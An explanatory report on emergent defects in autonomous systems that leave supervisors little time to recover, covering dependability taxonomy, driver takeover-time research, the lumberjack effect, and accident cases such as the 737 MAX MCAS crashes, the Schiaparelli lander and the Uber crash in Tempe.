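# Emergent defects in autonomous systems that leave supervisors little time to recover

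## What emergent autonomy defects are

An emergent autonomy defect is a fault in how an autonomous system's parts, its surroundings and its human supervisors interact. The fault doesn't show when an engineer examines any one part alone. Such defects have appeared in aircraft, road vehicles, financial markets, computing infrastructure and AI agents. Many do little harm, but the dangerous ones occur in systems that act fast or with great force, where supervisors may have almost no time left to act when they notice the first sign of trouble. The terms for describing these defects come mostly from computer scientists who study dependable systems and from researchers who study pilots in automated cockpits.

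### Autonomous systems and their supervisors

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. This excludes management by consent, in which an operator must approve the machine's decisions. An autonomous system need not be sophisticated. A speaker quoted by the US National Academies took the term to mean little more than "highly automated", and gave as an early example the unmanned balloons, loaded with explosives, that Austria sent against Venice in 1849.

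A supervisor is the person or team responsible for noticing misbehaviour and stepping in, such as a flight crew or an on-call engineer. A system's authority is how far and how strongly it may act without permission. Autonomy and authority vary separately. A thermostat acts all day without approval but can do little more than run a boiler. An aircraft system that can move the tail surfaces against the pilots' inputs has great authority, even if it rarely acts.

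### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard description of how a system goes wrong. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong internal state. The error can then cause a failure, which is wrong behaviour that others experience. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error can disappear before it has any outside effect, for instance when a program overwrites the bad value.

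In *Soteria*, for example, Celik, McDaniel and Tan (2018) analysed apps that control household devices on Samsung's SmartThings platform. One smoke-alarm app had a bug (the fault) that returned it to its no-alarm state while smoke was still present (the error), so the siren stopped moments after it started (the failure). The failure of one component is also a fault in the larger system that relies on it, so the chain from fault to failure continues there.

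Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what a system is for rather than against its specification. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail because the specification left something out, and people may recognise the omission only from its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues also observe that most development faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive. These faults become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which makes them very hard to reproduce.

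Calling anything *the* fault is a judgement, which Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge by defining a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise by the physician Cook, rejects the idea of a root cause altogether. It argues that catastrophes happen when small, apparently innocuous failures combine, each necessary but sufficient only together. An emergent defect is roughly this kind of fault, a combination of contributors. An engineer who removes one contributor may prevent the accident, but this doesn't show that the contributor was defective.

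### Verified parts that fail together

A system can fail in operation even after engineers have checked every component and the combinations they intend. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, offered two explanations in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a talk he first gave in January 2012.

One is the unanticipated requirement. The designers prove that the system has properties P, Q and R, but it also needed a property S that nobody thought of. S is easy to miss because it may have meaning only for the whole system and not for its parts. For example, "collision" matters to an automated car but has no meaning for its brake, steering or accelerator individually. Rushby notes that anyone who had tried to verify S would have found the failure.

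The other is the unanticipated interaction, which Rushby sketches in symbols. Write A‖B for components A and B running together, ⊢ for "satisfies" and ⊬ for "does not satisfy". Then all of the following can hold at once:

A‖B ⊢ P,  A‖C ⊢ Q,  A‖B‖C ⊬ P

A and B together satisfy P, and A and C together satisfy Q, but all three together violate P. Some behaviour of C, perhaps one of its own failures, disturbs what A and B do together. A and B still behave correctly, and so does C with respect to Q.

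In a smart home, an emergent defect can occur even when every component works correctly. Suppose a smoke-alarm app opens the water valve to run the sprinklers during a fire, and a leak app closes the same valve when a pipe leaks. With both apps installed, a fire starts the sprinklers, the moisture sensor detects the water, and the leak app shuts off the supply.

Celik and colleagues found this conflict by model checking, a technique that explores the states a simplified model of the software can reach. They tested 65 apps against 35 desirable properties. Nine apps broke a property on their own, and combinations of apps produced eleven violations that no app produced alone. The violations occurred in models extracted from code, so the count indicates how readily such interactions arise, not how often they have hurt anyone.

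The two apps in the example interact through a valve and a wet floor, without exchanging any messages. *Composing Safe Systems?* (Rushby, 2011) distinguishes interactions along a pathway nobody anticipated from unexpected behaviour along a known one. Inside a computer, engineers can close many unintended pathways by isolating each program's memory and processor time. This doesn't close physical pathways, such as the one between Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks, which Rushby gives as an example.

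For most purposes, reasoning about a system from its separately checked parts works well enough, since people can tolerate a laptop that occasionally locks up. It works less well for properties that must always hold, above all safety. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

### Emergent, or only unexpected?

Rushby suspected that the word "emergence" was "more glitter than substance" here. Traditionally, a quality is emergent when it differs in kind from the qualities of the parts, as the temperature of a gas differs from the velocities of its atoms. A weaker version holds that the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts, but that only simulation will reveal it. Rushby replied that needing simulation reflects the state of our theories. Traffic jams look emergent until the model includes the rule that, in heavy traffic,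 faster cars cannot overtake slower ones and have to brake.

Rushby thought failures in complex systems were probably just unexpected, and attributed them all to ignorance of the requirements, of what each component can do, or of how the components interact. Rushby still kept the term "emergent" because, in complicated enough settings, treating these failures as different in kind from the usual ones may help.

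A case in the 2011 paper supports the doubt. Many safety-critical systems use a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors perform the same calculation f on the same input x and the pair shuts down if the answers differ. The pair can obviously deliver a wrong result if both processors fail in the same way, but an automated search of a very abstract model found that it can also do so when both are healthy. The component that distributes the input sends a wrong value y to one processor and a different wrong value z to the other, and f(y) happens to equal f(z) but not f(x). The answers agree, so the pair delivers a wrong result.

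Analysts often replace f with a simple function such as x + 1. That would have hidden the defect, because x + 1 never gives the same answer for two different inputs. Once someone knows of the defect, they can easily fix it by having each processor pass on its input along with its answer, so that the check covers both.

Researchers disagree about how well people can predict emergent behavior. The Surfing Complexity blog post *safe by design* (2020) quotes an unpublished paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that because people design engineered systems and know the design, "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior". Rushby is less confident, because some systems have no accurate description simpler than themselves, so any analysis of a simplified model leaves something out.

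Rushby concluded that widespread emergent misbehaviour seems inevitable, but the accident record does not settle the question. In a later version of the talk, *On Emergent Misbehavior And How MILS Could Help*, Rushby (2013) notes that safety-critical code in aircraft and spacecraft doubles in size every two years without the accident rate doubling too.

This report therefore calls a defect "emergent" when the fault lies in an interaction, whether or not anyone could have predicted the result.

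### How supervisors come to be surprised

The interacting parts include people, whose role aviation researchers have studied closely. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew together simulator studies, surveys and incident reports from automated cockpits. Pilots repeatedly asked "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" Woods, Sarter and their colleague Charles Billings called these situations automation surprises, in which the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect or does not do something they did expect.

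The problem starts well before the crew notices it. A pilot may give an input that would be right in one mode while the system is in another, or the automation may change mode on its own, based on earlier inputs, sensor readings and its internal logic. From then on, the crew is wrong about what the system will do, and the displays rarely reveal the mismatch. Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly discovered it from the aircraft's behaviour, when it flew past the point where it should have begun to descend or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then, the crew may not have enough time to recover.

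Their evidence suggests that automation is most likely to surprise users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Woods and Sarter saw these mismatches directly in full-mission simulations. In everyday flying they occurred occasionally, usually without significant consequences, but they contributed significantly to a small number of accidents and near misses. The harmless cases are precursors, earlier events that show the mechanism of a later serious failure.

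Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still considered automation surprises a significant safety concern and described two different ways of explaining them. One compares the individual's thinking with a norm, while the other examines how people and machines make sense of a situation together. The second fits the evidence on modes better because, as Woods and Sarter point out, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently depending on the mode.

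Woods and Sarter also heard from pilots and instructors about automation that was strong, sometimes silent, and difficult to direct when time was short. *Strong* means that the system has the authority to take large actions by itself. *Silent* means that a supervisor cannot easily tell what the system is doing or about to do. The information may well be on a display, but one pilot said of the cockpit's mode indications that changes can always "sneak in unless you stare at it". *Difficult to direct* means that a supervisor who has spotted the problem has no quick way to correct the system's course except to switch it off and take over the whole task while the situation deteriorates.

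These properties do the most damage in combination, because clear displays give the supervisor of a strong system some time, and limited authority restricts the harm a silent system can do. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) warn of strong, silent systems that also cannot tell whether their model of the world is accurate, as happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

### Near-unrecoverable defects, breakage and attack

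A supervisor's time budget runs from the first sign anyone could notice to the point after which no available action can prevent the harm. A defect is near-unrecoverable when that budget is shorter, or barely longer, than the time a person needs to notice, understand and act. The term includes "near" because a way to recover often exists. Woods and Sarter describe accidents in which recovery was possible in principle, and reviewers who knew the outcome later asked how the crew could have missed the critical piece of information.

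In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) define a high-stakes system partly as one with "little chance for effective oversight to reverse errors". They attribute much of the danger to people and machines running separate decision loops, possibly at very different speeds.

Safety standards commonly assume that a human operator can make the final decision and either bring the system to a safe state or take control. Hugues and Cancila (2022) argue in *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* that this assumption no longer holds for increasingly autonomous machines, because they act too fast or have too many possible states for a human to handle. This is a position paper, and its claim needs to be supported with timings from real cases.

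Component breakage differs from an emergent defect because the fault lies inside one part, such as a worn bearing or a dead sensor, and an engineer who tests that part can find the fault and replace the part. Breakage can still contribute to an emergent defect. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, as Hugues and Cancila recount it, a relief valve stayed open after receiving the command to close. The control-room monitor showed the command instead of the valve's actual position, which led the operators to make wrong choices. Replacing the valve would have fixed the breakage but left the misleading display in place.

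Unlike attacks, emergent defects are unintentional. Avižienis and colleagues class a fault as malicious when someone introduces it to cause harm. Hugues and Cancila observe that a faulty sensor and an attacked one behave alike, so a supervisor may be unable to tell at the time whether a problem is a defect or an attack. An attacker can also exploit an existing emergent defect.

Emergent defects that are nearly impossible to recover from arise in four main ways: automation acts on a wrong picture of the world, automatic compensation hides a growing problem, failures spread from one automated system to another, and AI agents take actions that nobody can reverse.

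## How much time a supervisor has

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to get through several steps before the point of no return. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, divide a driver's takeover from automation into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. Other supervisors go through much the same steps: they must detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. If T is the time budget, recovery is possible only when

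t_detect + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_act < T

The sum assumes that the steps happen one after another. A driver can respond sooner by braking first and working out the reason afterwards. Acting before diagnosing is sensible when the same response suits nearly every likely cause, but risky when two faults look alike and need opposite corrections.

### Where the point of no return lies

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, gives the point of no return an exact meaning. Describe the system by its state x, the list of quantities that determine what it can do next, such as position and speed. Let H be the set of harmful states, such as all those in which a car is touching an obstacle. Then define

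B = { x₀ : starting from x₀, the system enters H at some later time under every possible sequence of commands }

B is a backward reachable set, so called because engineers compute it by starting from H and working backwards in time. The safe set is everything outside B. From any state in the safe set, at least one sequence of commands keeps the system out of H for good. The point of no return is the moment at which the system crosses from the safe set into B. (Control theorists also use "backward reachable set" for the larger set of states from which *some* sequence of commands leads to H. That set includes many states from which a supervisor could still recover.)

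Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, it cannot swerve, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Stopping takes v²/2a = 30²/16, or about 56 metres, so B contains every state in which the car is travelling at that speed less than 56 metres from the obstacle. If the obstacle comes into view at 150 metres, the collision is 5 seconds away but the point of no return is only 3.1 seconds away. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 112.5 metres to stop and the time to the point of no return falls to 1.25 seconds, but nothing on the dashboard shows the driver that the boundary has moved.

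Driving researchers usually report a longer time than the T in the inequality, because they measure to a later moment. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses "time budget" for the time until the car would reach the limit of what its automation can handle if it kept its speed and lane. In the invented example, the time budget would be the full 5 seconds, although the driver can't use the last 1.9.

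The boundary also depends on the skill of whoever takes over. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) ran a simulator experiment in which the automatic steering failed on a bend. One driver took over 0.46 seconds before the car would have left the road and still kept it in lane. Others took over with more time left, in one case 0.9 seconds, but ran off the road. Mole and colleagues used 0.5 seconds as the point of no return for their predictions and warned that this choice affects the results.

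An automatic system can intervene much closer to the boundary than a person can, because it needs almost no time to diagnose and decide. Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft works on this principle.

### Why an earlier alarm buys so little

Many failures grow in proportion to their own size, which makes the time budget shorter than intuition suggests. Take another invented example, in which a deviation doubles every 2 seconds and an alarm sounds when it reaches 10% of the critical value, beyond which no correction works. If d is the doubling time and a is the alarm threshold as a fraction of the critical value, the time left when the alarm sounds is

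T = d × log₂(1/a)

If the doubling time d is 2 seconds and the alarm threshold a is 10%, the supervisor's time T is about 6.6 seconds. Lowering the threshold to 5% adds one doubling time, or 2 seconds. Doubling T would require a threshold of 1%.

| Doubling time | Alarm at 10% | Alarm at 5% | Alarm at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3.3 s | 4.3 s | 6.6 s |
| 2 seconds | 6.6 s | 8.6 s | 13.3 s |
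| 10 seconds | 33 s | 43 s | 66 s |

Slowing the deviation's growth helps far more than making the alarm more sensitive. In the example, a deviation that starts at 0.1% of the critical value takes 19.9 seconds to become critical, and it can go unnoticed for the first 13.3 seconds because the alarm triggers only at 10%.

Lower thresholds also have a drawback, since small deviations are common and most are harmless. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it.

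### How long drivers take when asked

Most measurements of human takeover come from research on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. Takeover time is the time from this request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers generally identify as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% down.

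Liang and colleagues report two large collections of such times. Across 520 cases from the research literature, study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. For 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, they calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from the published data. The manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

A budget of 6.6 seconds is well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but a minority of drivers need much longer than average. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, also found that the mean and the standard deviation rise together, so conditions that slow the typical driver also increase the variation between drivers. A designer who assumes one fixed reaction time, as aircraft certification has done for pilots, ignores the slowest people,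 who are the most likely to have an accident.

The first input is also only the start of a recovery. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times measured in various studies from the time budgets those studies recommended. On average, takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets left another 6.00 seconds. Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds, but some researchers found that drivers still understood the situation poorly with that much time.

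*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario from an earlier study that shows what a driver needs the extra seconds for. The driver is reading a text while the car follows another vehicle at 110 km/h. The vehicle in front changes lane and reveals a stationary one, 8 seconds ahead, and the automation issues a takeover request. Two faster cars are coming up in the left lane, and the first enters the driver's blind spot 3 seconds after the request. A driver who hasn't checked the mirror by then may steer into it. In the earlier study, 59% of participants hit another vehicle.

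Schnebelen and colleagues cite evidence that a distracting task does not delay drivers in returning their hands to the wheel but does make the takeover worse. They conclude that the main difficulty is perceiving and understanding the situation. Takeover times largely don't measure this difficulty, because a driver can operate the controls promptly without having understood much.

### How long they take when nobody asks

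A driver who receives a takeover request learns at once that there is a problem and that the remedy is to take control, so detection takes almost no time and diagnosis can be brief. An emergent defect often comes without a request because the automation has not detected a problem. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a visual signal alone or no signal, and sooner if they had already been through another takeover in the same experiment. Someone supervising a system with a rare, unannounced defect has neither an alert nor a recent takeover to prepare them.

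Mole and colleagues studied such "silent" failures directly. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car on a bend, and at some point in each trial the automatic steering began to drift without any alert. Mole and colleagues varied the drift so that, without intervention, the car would leave the road anywhere between 2 and 20 seconds later. If F is that time and M is the time still left when the driver took over, then on average

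M = 0.33 + 0.36F

Each extra second of budget therefore added only 0.36 seconds to the margin, because drivers took 0.64 seconds longer to respond. With F = 2 seconds, the formula gives a response after about 1 second and a margin of 1.05 seconds. With F = 8 seconds, the response comes after 4.8 seconds and the margin is 3.2 seconds. One explanation is that people respond to accumulated error, so a small error has to last longer before they act on it. Similarly, Liang and colleagues report that when drivers are asked to take over, longer budgets generally lead to longer takeover times, though also to better takeovers.

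The participants left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but they were young, were watching the road, had no traffic around them, and experienced dozens of failures in an hour. Mole and colleagues used their results to simulate failures in which a car goes straight on at a bend. The car would leave its lane in 1.6 seconds on a typical British rural bend and 2.7 seconds on a typical motorway bend. When they added a 1-second delay, roughly what earlier research suggests surprise adds to a driver's response time, more than 75% of these failures ended outside the lane. This is a model's extrapolation from a slow simulated car, but it shows how sharply the outcome can change when the time available is nearly equal to the driver's response time.

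Participants who had to listen for target letters in a stream of spoken letters took over with about 0.1 seconds less margin and made initial steering corrections about 12% smaller. Mole and colleagues predicted that, for a failure with a 2-second budget, this task would raise the share of drivers taking over too late from 1.3% to 4.4%.

Tests with real cars suggest that warnings can come too late to help, if they come at all. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two production models with combined steering and speed assistance on a closed track in Chengdu. Neither car issued a takeover request. When the cars drifted out of lane on bends, the lane-departure warning came 0.47 to 0.79 seconds beforehand, and the lane-keeping function switched off at the same moment.

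Li and colleagues also reconstructed two crashes from 2022. In one, the car entered a curved motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing. Its steering assistance switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before impact, and the rest of the system switched off 0.65 seconds later. The driver braked and steered 1.65 seconds after the steering assistance stopped, faster than the average response to an explicit request to take over, but the car hit the guardrail 0.75 seconds later at 87 km/h. An attentive driver might have noticed earlier that the car was not slowing for the exit.

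In the other crash, a car under driver assistance drove towards roadworks on a straight, lit expressway. It was 250 metres away 10 seconds before the collision, with nothing blocking the view, but the driver took over only 1.49 seconds before impact. By most of the figures above, the driver had enough time to respond, but detecting the problem took nearly all of it.

Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over speed control. These minimums deserve caution because both include 1.40 seconds, the average time before collision at which test drivers took over when the car had missed an obstacle. Under the test rules, drivers had to wait until a collision was 2 seconds away or less. The steering figure also includes 0.47 seconds, which is how late one car's warning came and does not measure how fast people react.

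### Why better automation can make takeovers worse

A more reliable system fails less often, but its supervisor may respond less well when it does. *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) traces this argument to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. Research on vigilance since the 1940s has shown that people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. In 1987 James Reason, who studied human error, added that automation takes away the practice operators need to be able to take over.

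Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, describes problems that correspond to terms in the inequality. Supervisors look at a reliable system less, which lengthens detection. They also lose track of its state because they no longer control it themselves, which lengthens diagnosis. Their manual skills fade, so they act more slowly or less accurately. These problems are worst at the first failure, which supervisors don't expect.

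Wickens and colleagues call the resulting trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The tree's height stands for the degree of automation, which is how much of the work of assessing, deciding and acting the machine takes over. An aircraft collision aid that displays nearby traffic has a low degree, and one that commands "climb" has a high degree. A higher degree should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues recount in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a meta-analysis of 18 studies supported both predictions.

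In one experiment Wickens describes, participants moved a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. Some steered it by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some let an autopilot follow the line. After six faultless trials, the system received wrong coordinates on the seventh, and the line led into a table. The proximity warning failed too. The autopilot gave the best speed and accuracy on the normal trials, but its supervisors did worst on the seventh. The guidance line alone improved performance on the normal trials and did little harm when it failed.

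In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft that might conflict. For the others, it resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups it missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the ones it missed, but they fixed about the same proportion as the other group. The simulation evidently left enough time that the delay didn't reduce how many conflicts they fixed. In a system that gives supervisors only 10 seconds to respond, the same delay would make them too late.

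The main evidence against the effect comes from a setting much closer to real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator, using several degrees of automation in the system that guided them through test procedures. The operators did not perform worse during failures as automation increased, and their awareness of the situation improved on the measure used. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

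In their reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment had not tested what happens when the automation itself is wrong, because a valve in the plant had failed while the automation kept working. They added that the study had only eight crews per condition and did not measure routine performance, and that operators did report feeling more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation. They conceded that their meta-analysis contained few data from professionals in realistic settings, and left open whether the effect applies there.

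The objection about the valve seems the strongest, and it suggests that both sides may be right. Working automation can help people manage a fault elsewhere, but when the automation itself misbehaves, people who have relied on it more are worse placed to respond. Emergent defects are often of this second kind. The laboratory evidence on such faults is fairly consistent, but it comes largely from students with brief training, so nobody knows how large the effect is for an experienced crew.

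Better displays may reduce the penalty. In an experiment reported by Wickens, 48 people who had worked in air traffic control used an aid that recommended manoeuvres. When the aid first gave bad advice, sending one aircraft towards a third, those who also had a display of aircraft altitudes coped much better than those without.

Young and Stanton prefer a more drastic remedy, which they call the cliff-edge principle. Under it, people stay in active control until automation can do the whole task with no human fallback, then hand over completely. Young and Stanton acknowledge a serious objection to waiting, which is that some models suggest automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They answer that the same sensors could inform drivers in the meantime, for example by warning them how fast they are closing on the car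 in front.

### Damage before a person regains control

The inequality treats harm as a single event that a supervisor either prevents or doesn't. But many systems do harm through a series of actions, each with its own point of no return, so it matters how much harm they do before someone stops them. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) calls this "damage potential", the amount of damage a malfunctioning system could do before a human operator can take corrective action.

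Scharre says damage potential depends on how hazardous the task and its setting are and on how long it takes to correct a failure. If a machine stops after each task and waits for approval, a person can halt it before the next one. A supervised system keeps going until someone intervenes, so its damage potential can be high if it works much faster than people react. Scharre calls a system fully autonomous if nobody can correct it until it has finished. For weapons, Scharre also considers the rate of attack, the amount of ammunition and the geographic reach.

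A means of intervening is useful only if someone can use it in time. Scharre calls the steering wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic "merely the illusion of control", especially if the driver is not paying attention. In a slow car with an attentive supervisor, a steering wheel and brake do add protection. The supervisor may not prevent the first collision but can keep the car from causing more.

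Scharre also points out that identical systems are likely to share any software flaw, so the relevant figure is the total damage that all the copies in use could do. In the simplest case, N copies that each take r harmful actions per second, at a cost of c per action, do N × r × c × t of damage in the t seconds before somebody stops them. Suppose 50 copies of a purchasing program each place 2 bad orders a second, each order loses $10, and the on-call engineer needs 5 minutes to stop them. The loss is 50 × 2 × $10 × 300, or $300,000. Stopping them in half the time would halve the loss, and so would limiting each copy to one order a second. A cap of 100 orders per copy would hold the loss to $50,000 even if the engineer never noticed.

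## Automation acting on a wrong picture of the world

Software that controls a machine acts on an estimate of the world, which it computes from sensor readings and its designers' assumptions. If the estimate is wrong, the software can work as designed and still cause an accident.

### From a bad input to a dangerous action

Automation software estimates the state of a system, then follows a rule that selects an action for that estimated state. Suppose the rule selects the right action for every state. The machine then behaves properly as long as the estimate stays close to the true state. When a faulty or misread input pushes the estimate away from the true state, the machine does what would be right in a situation that doesn't exist. An engineer who tests the rule with correct states will find nothing wrong with it.

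Many controllers keep a single state estimate, x̂, and no measure of its uncertainty, so they act as forcefully on a bad estimate as on a good one. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods call such automation literal-minded, an idea they trace to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950.

A false estimate leads to an accident when the supervisor cannot counter the resulting action. The automation may move a control faster than a person can move it back, or start again as soon as the person lets go. It may also act where nobody can reach it in time. The bad input often misleads the supervisor too, because the displays and control software may use the same sensor.

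### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added to improve the aircraft's handling when a pilot flew manually with the flaps up and a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and an aircraft stalls if it gets too large. MCAS responded to a high reading by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one.

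Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. Technicians had installed it the day before, after faults on earlier flights, and their test had not revealed the error, according to the official Indonesian report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of an approaching stall. Other alerts then warned that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The bad sensor caused all these warnings, but none of them identified it. The alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors was not available on this aircraft, and neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

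The flaps came fully up just under two minutes after lift-off. The automatic trim immediately pushed the nose down for about 10 seconds, moving the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units on its scale. The captain then used the electric trim switches for 5 seconds and brought it back to 4.7. By these figures, the automation moved the stabiliser at about 0.23 units per second and the captain at about 0.18, so the captain would need roughly 13 seconds to undo one full activation.

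The crew, who didn't know MCAS existed, then extended the flaps again, which disabled it. They retracted the flaps about two minutes later, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of why. MCAS activated as soon as the flaps were up.

KNKT counted 11 activations over the next 154 seconds, about one every 15 seconds. The captain trimmed the nose back up after each one and kept the stabiliser between about 4.7 and 6.3 units. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading aloud the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he had at first been unable to find, and the air traffic controller gave four heading instructions in about a minute. The aircraft hit the sea roughly 11 minutes after lift-off.

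The crew detected trouble immediately and had minutes to respond, but they never diagnosed it. They could have stopped the repeated activations by cutting off electric power to the stabiliser trim, as another crew had done when the same fault occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That earlier crew reported some of the malfunctions after landing but didn't mention the shaking column or the cut-off, so the next crew didn't learn about either.

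By the time of the second accident, pilots had a procedure, which was to cut off the electric trim and turn the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel in the cockpit. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes that accident, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped from 35.7 to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right sensor's stayed near 15. The first MCAS activation lasted 9 seconds. The pilot pulled on the column with more than 90 pounds of force and trimmed the nose up, but MCAS activated again 5 seconds after the trimming stopped. A third activation did not move the stabiliser, because the crew had cut off the electric trim.

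MCAS could not act for more than two and a half minutes, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. Dekker and Woods explain that the crew could not correct this with the trim wheel because the aircraft was flying too fast for them to overcome the force of the air on the tail. That force grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so it would nearly double if an aircraft accelerated from, for example, 250 to 350 knots. The crew's other way to move the stabiliser was the electric trim, but switching that back on also restored MCAS.

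The last activation came about 5 seconds after the crew's final electric trim input and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1 over about 5 seconds. Within 3.5 seconds the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it, and the descent rate rose from 100 to more than 5,000 feet per minute. The crew pulled with up to 110 pounds of force, but the nose kept falling. The recorders stopped about 23 seconds after the activation began.

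Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have recovered. The Ethiopian statement of probable cause, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, calls the activation of MCAS "unrecoverable". In a news release, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. AirlineGeeks' *Ethiopia Releases Final Boeing 737 MAX Accident Report, U.S. Authorities Question Report* reports the US view that the aircraft would have stayed controllable if the crew had reduced thrust and used the electric trim properly.

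The Lion Air data partly support the US view, because the captain held off MCAS with electric trim for two and a half minutes. If the same was possible on flight 302, the aircraft was still recoverable when MCAS first activated. But the Lion Air aircraft crashed too. In practice, "near-unrecoverable" means that recovery depends on countering every activation amid several misleading alarms.

### The Schiaparelli Mars lander

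The European Space Agency lost its Schiaparelli lander in October 2016 after a brief bad sensor reading. The agency's inquiry traced the loss to the moments after the parachute opened, when the lander swung more violently than its designers had expected. Its rotation sensor saturated, meaning it reported the largest value it could, and stayed saturated for longer than expected.

The software calculated the lander's orientation by adding up these rotation readings over time. If θ̂ is the estimated tilt and ω the measured rate of rotation, then

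θ̂(t) = θ̂(0) + ∫ω dt

Any error in the angular rate ω accumulates in the angle estimate θ̂ and remains after the sensor recovers. In a hypothetical case, the sensor sticks at 120 degrees per second for one second while the lander swings back and forth and returns to its starting angle. The estimate is then wrong by 120 degrees.

The lander's radar then began measuring the distance to the ground. To turn that distance d into a height, the software corrected for tilt:

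h = d × cos θ̂

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the radar correctly measures 4,000 metres. If the lander is hanging almost straight, with a tilt of 10 degrees, its height is about 3,940 metres. But if the software estimates the tilt at 130 degrees, the formula gives about −2,570 metres, which is below the surface. Schiaparelli's software calculated a negative altitude in this way and acted as if the lander were at the ground. While the lander was still kilometres up, the software released the parachute, fired the braking thrusters only briefly and switched on equipment meant for use after landing. The lander then fell to the surface.

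Nobody could have intervened, because radio signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, and the parachute would have been gone before anyone here could see that something was wrong. In the inequality, detection alone took longer than the whole time budget.

A falling lander cannot be below the ground, so a simple check could have rejected the negative altitude. The designers would still have needed to decide what the software should do then. An aircraft can fly without MCAS, but a lander that has lost track of its height must still release its parachute at some point, perhaps using a timer or the radar distance alone.

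### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors worked, and a person was sitting at the controls. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, about twice the average time drivers need to take over when asked. It then predicted for more than 4 seconds that she would not be in the car's way.

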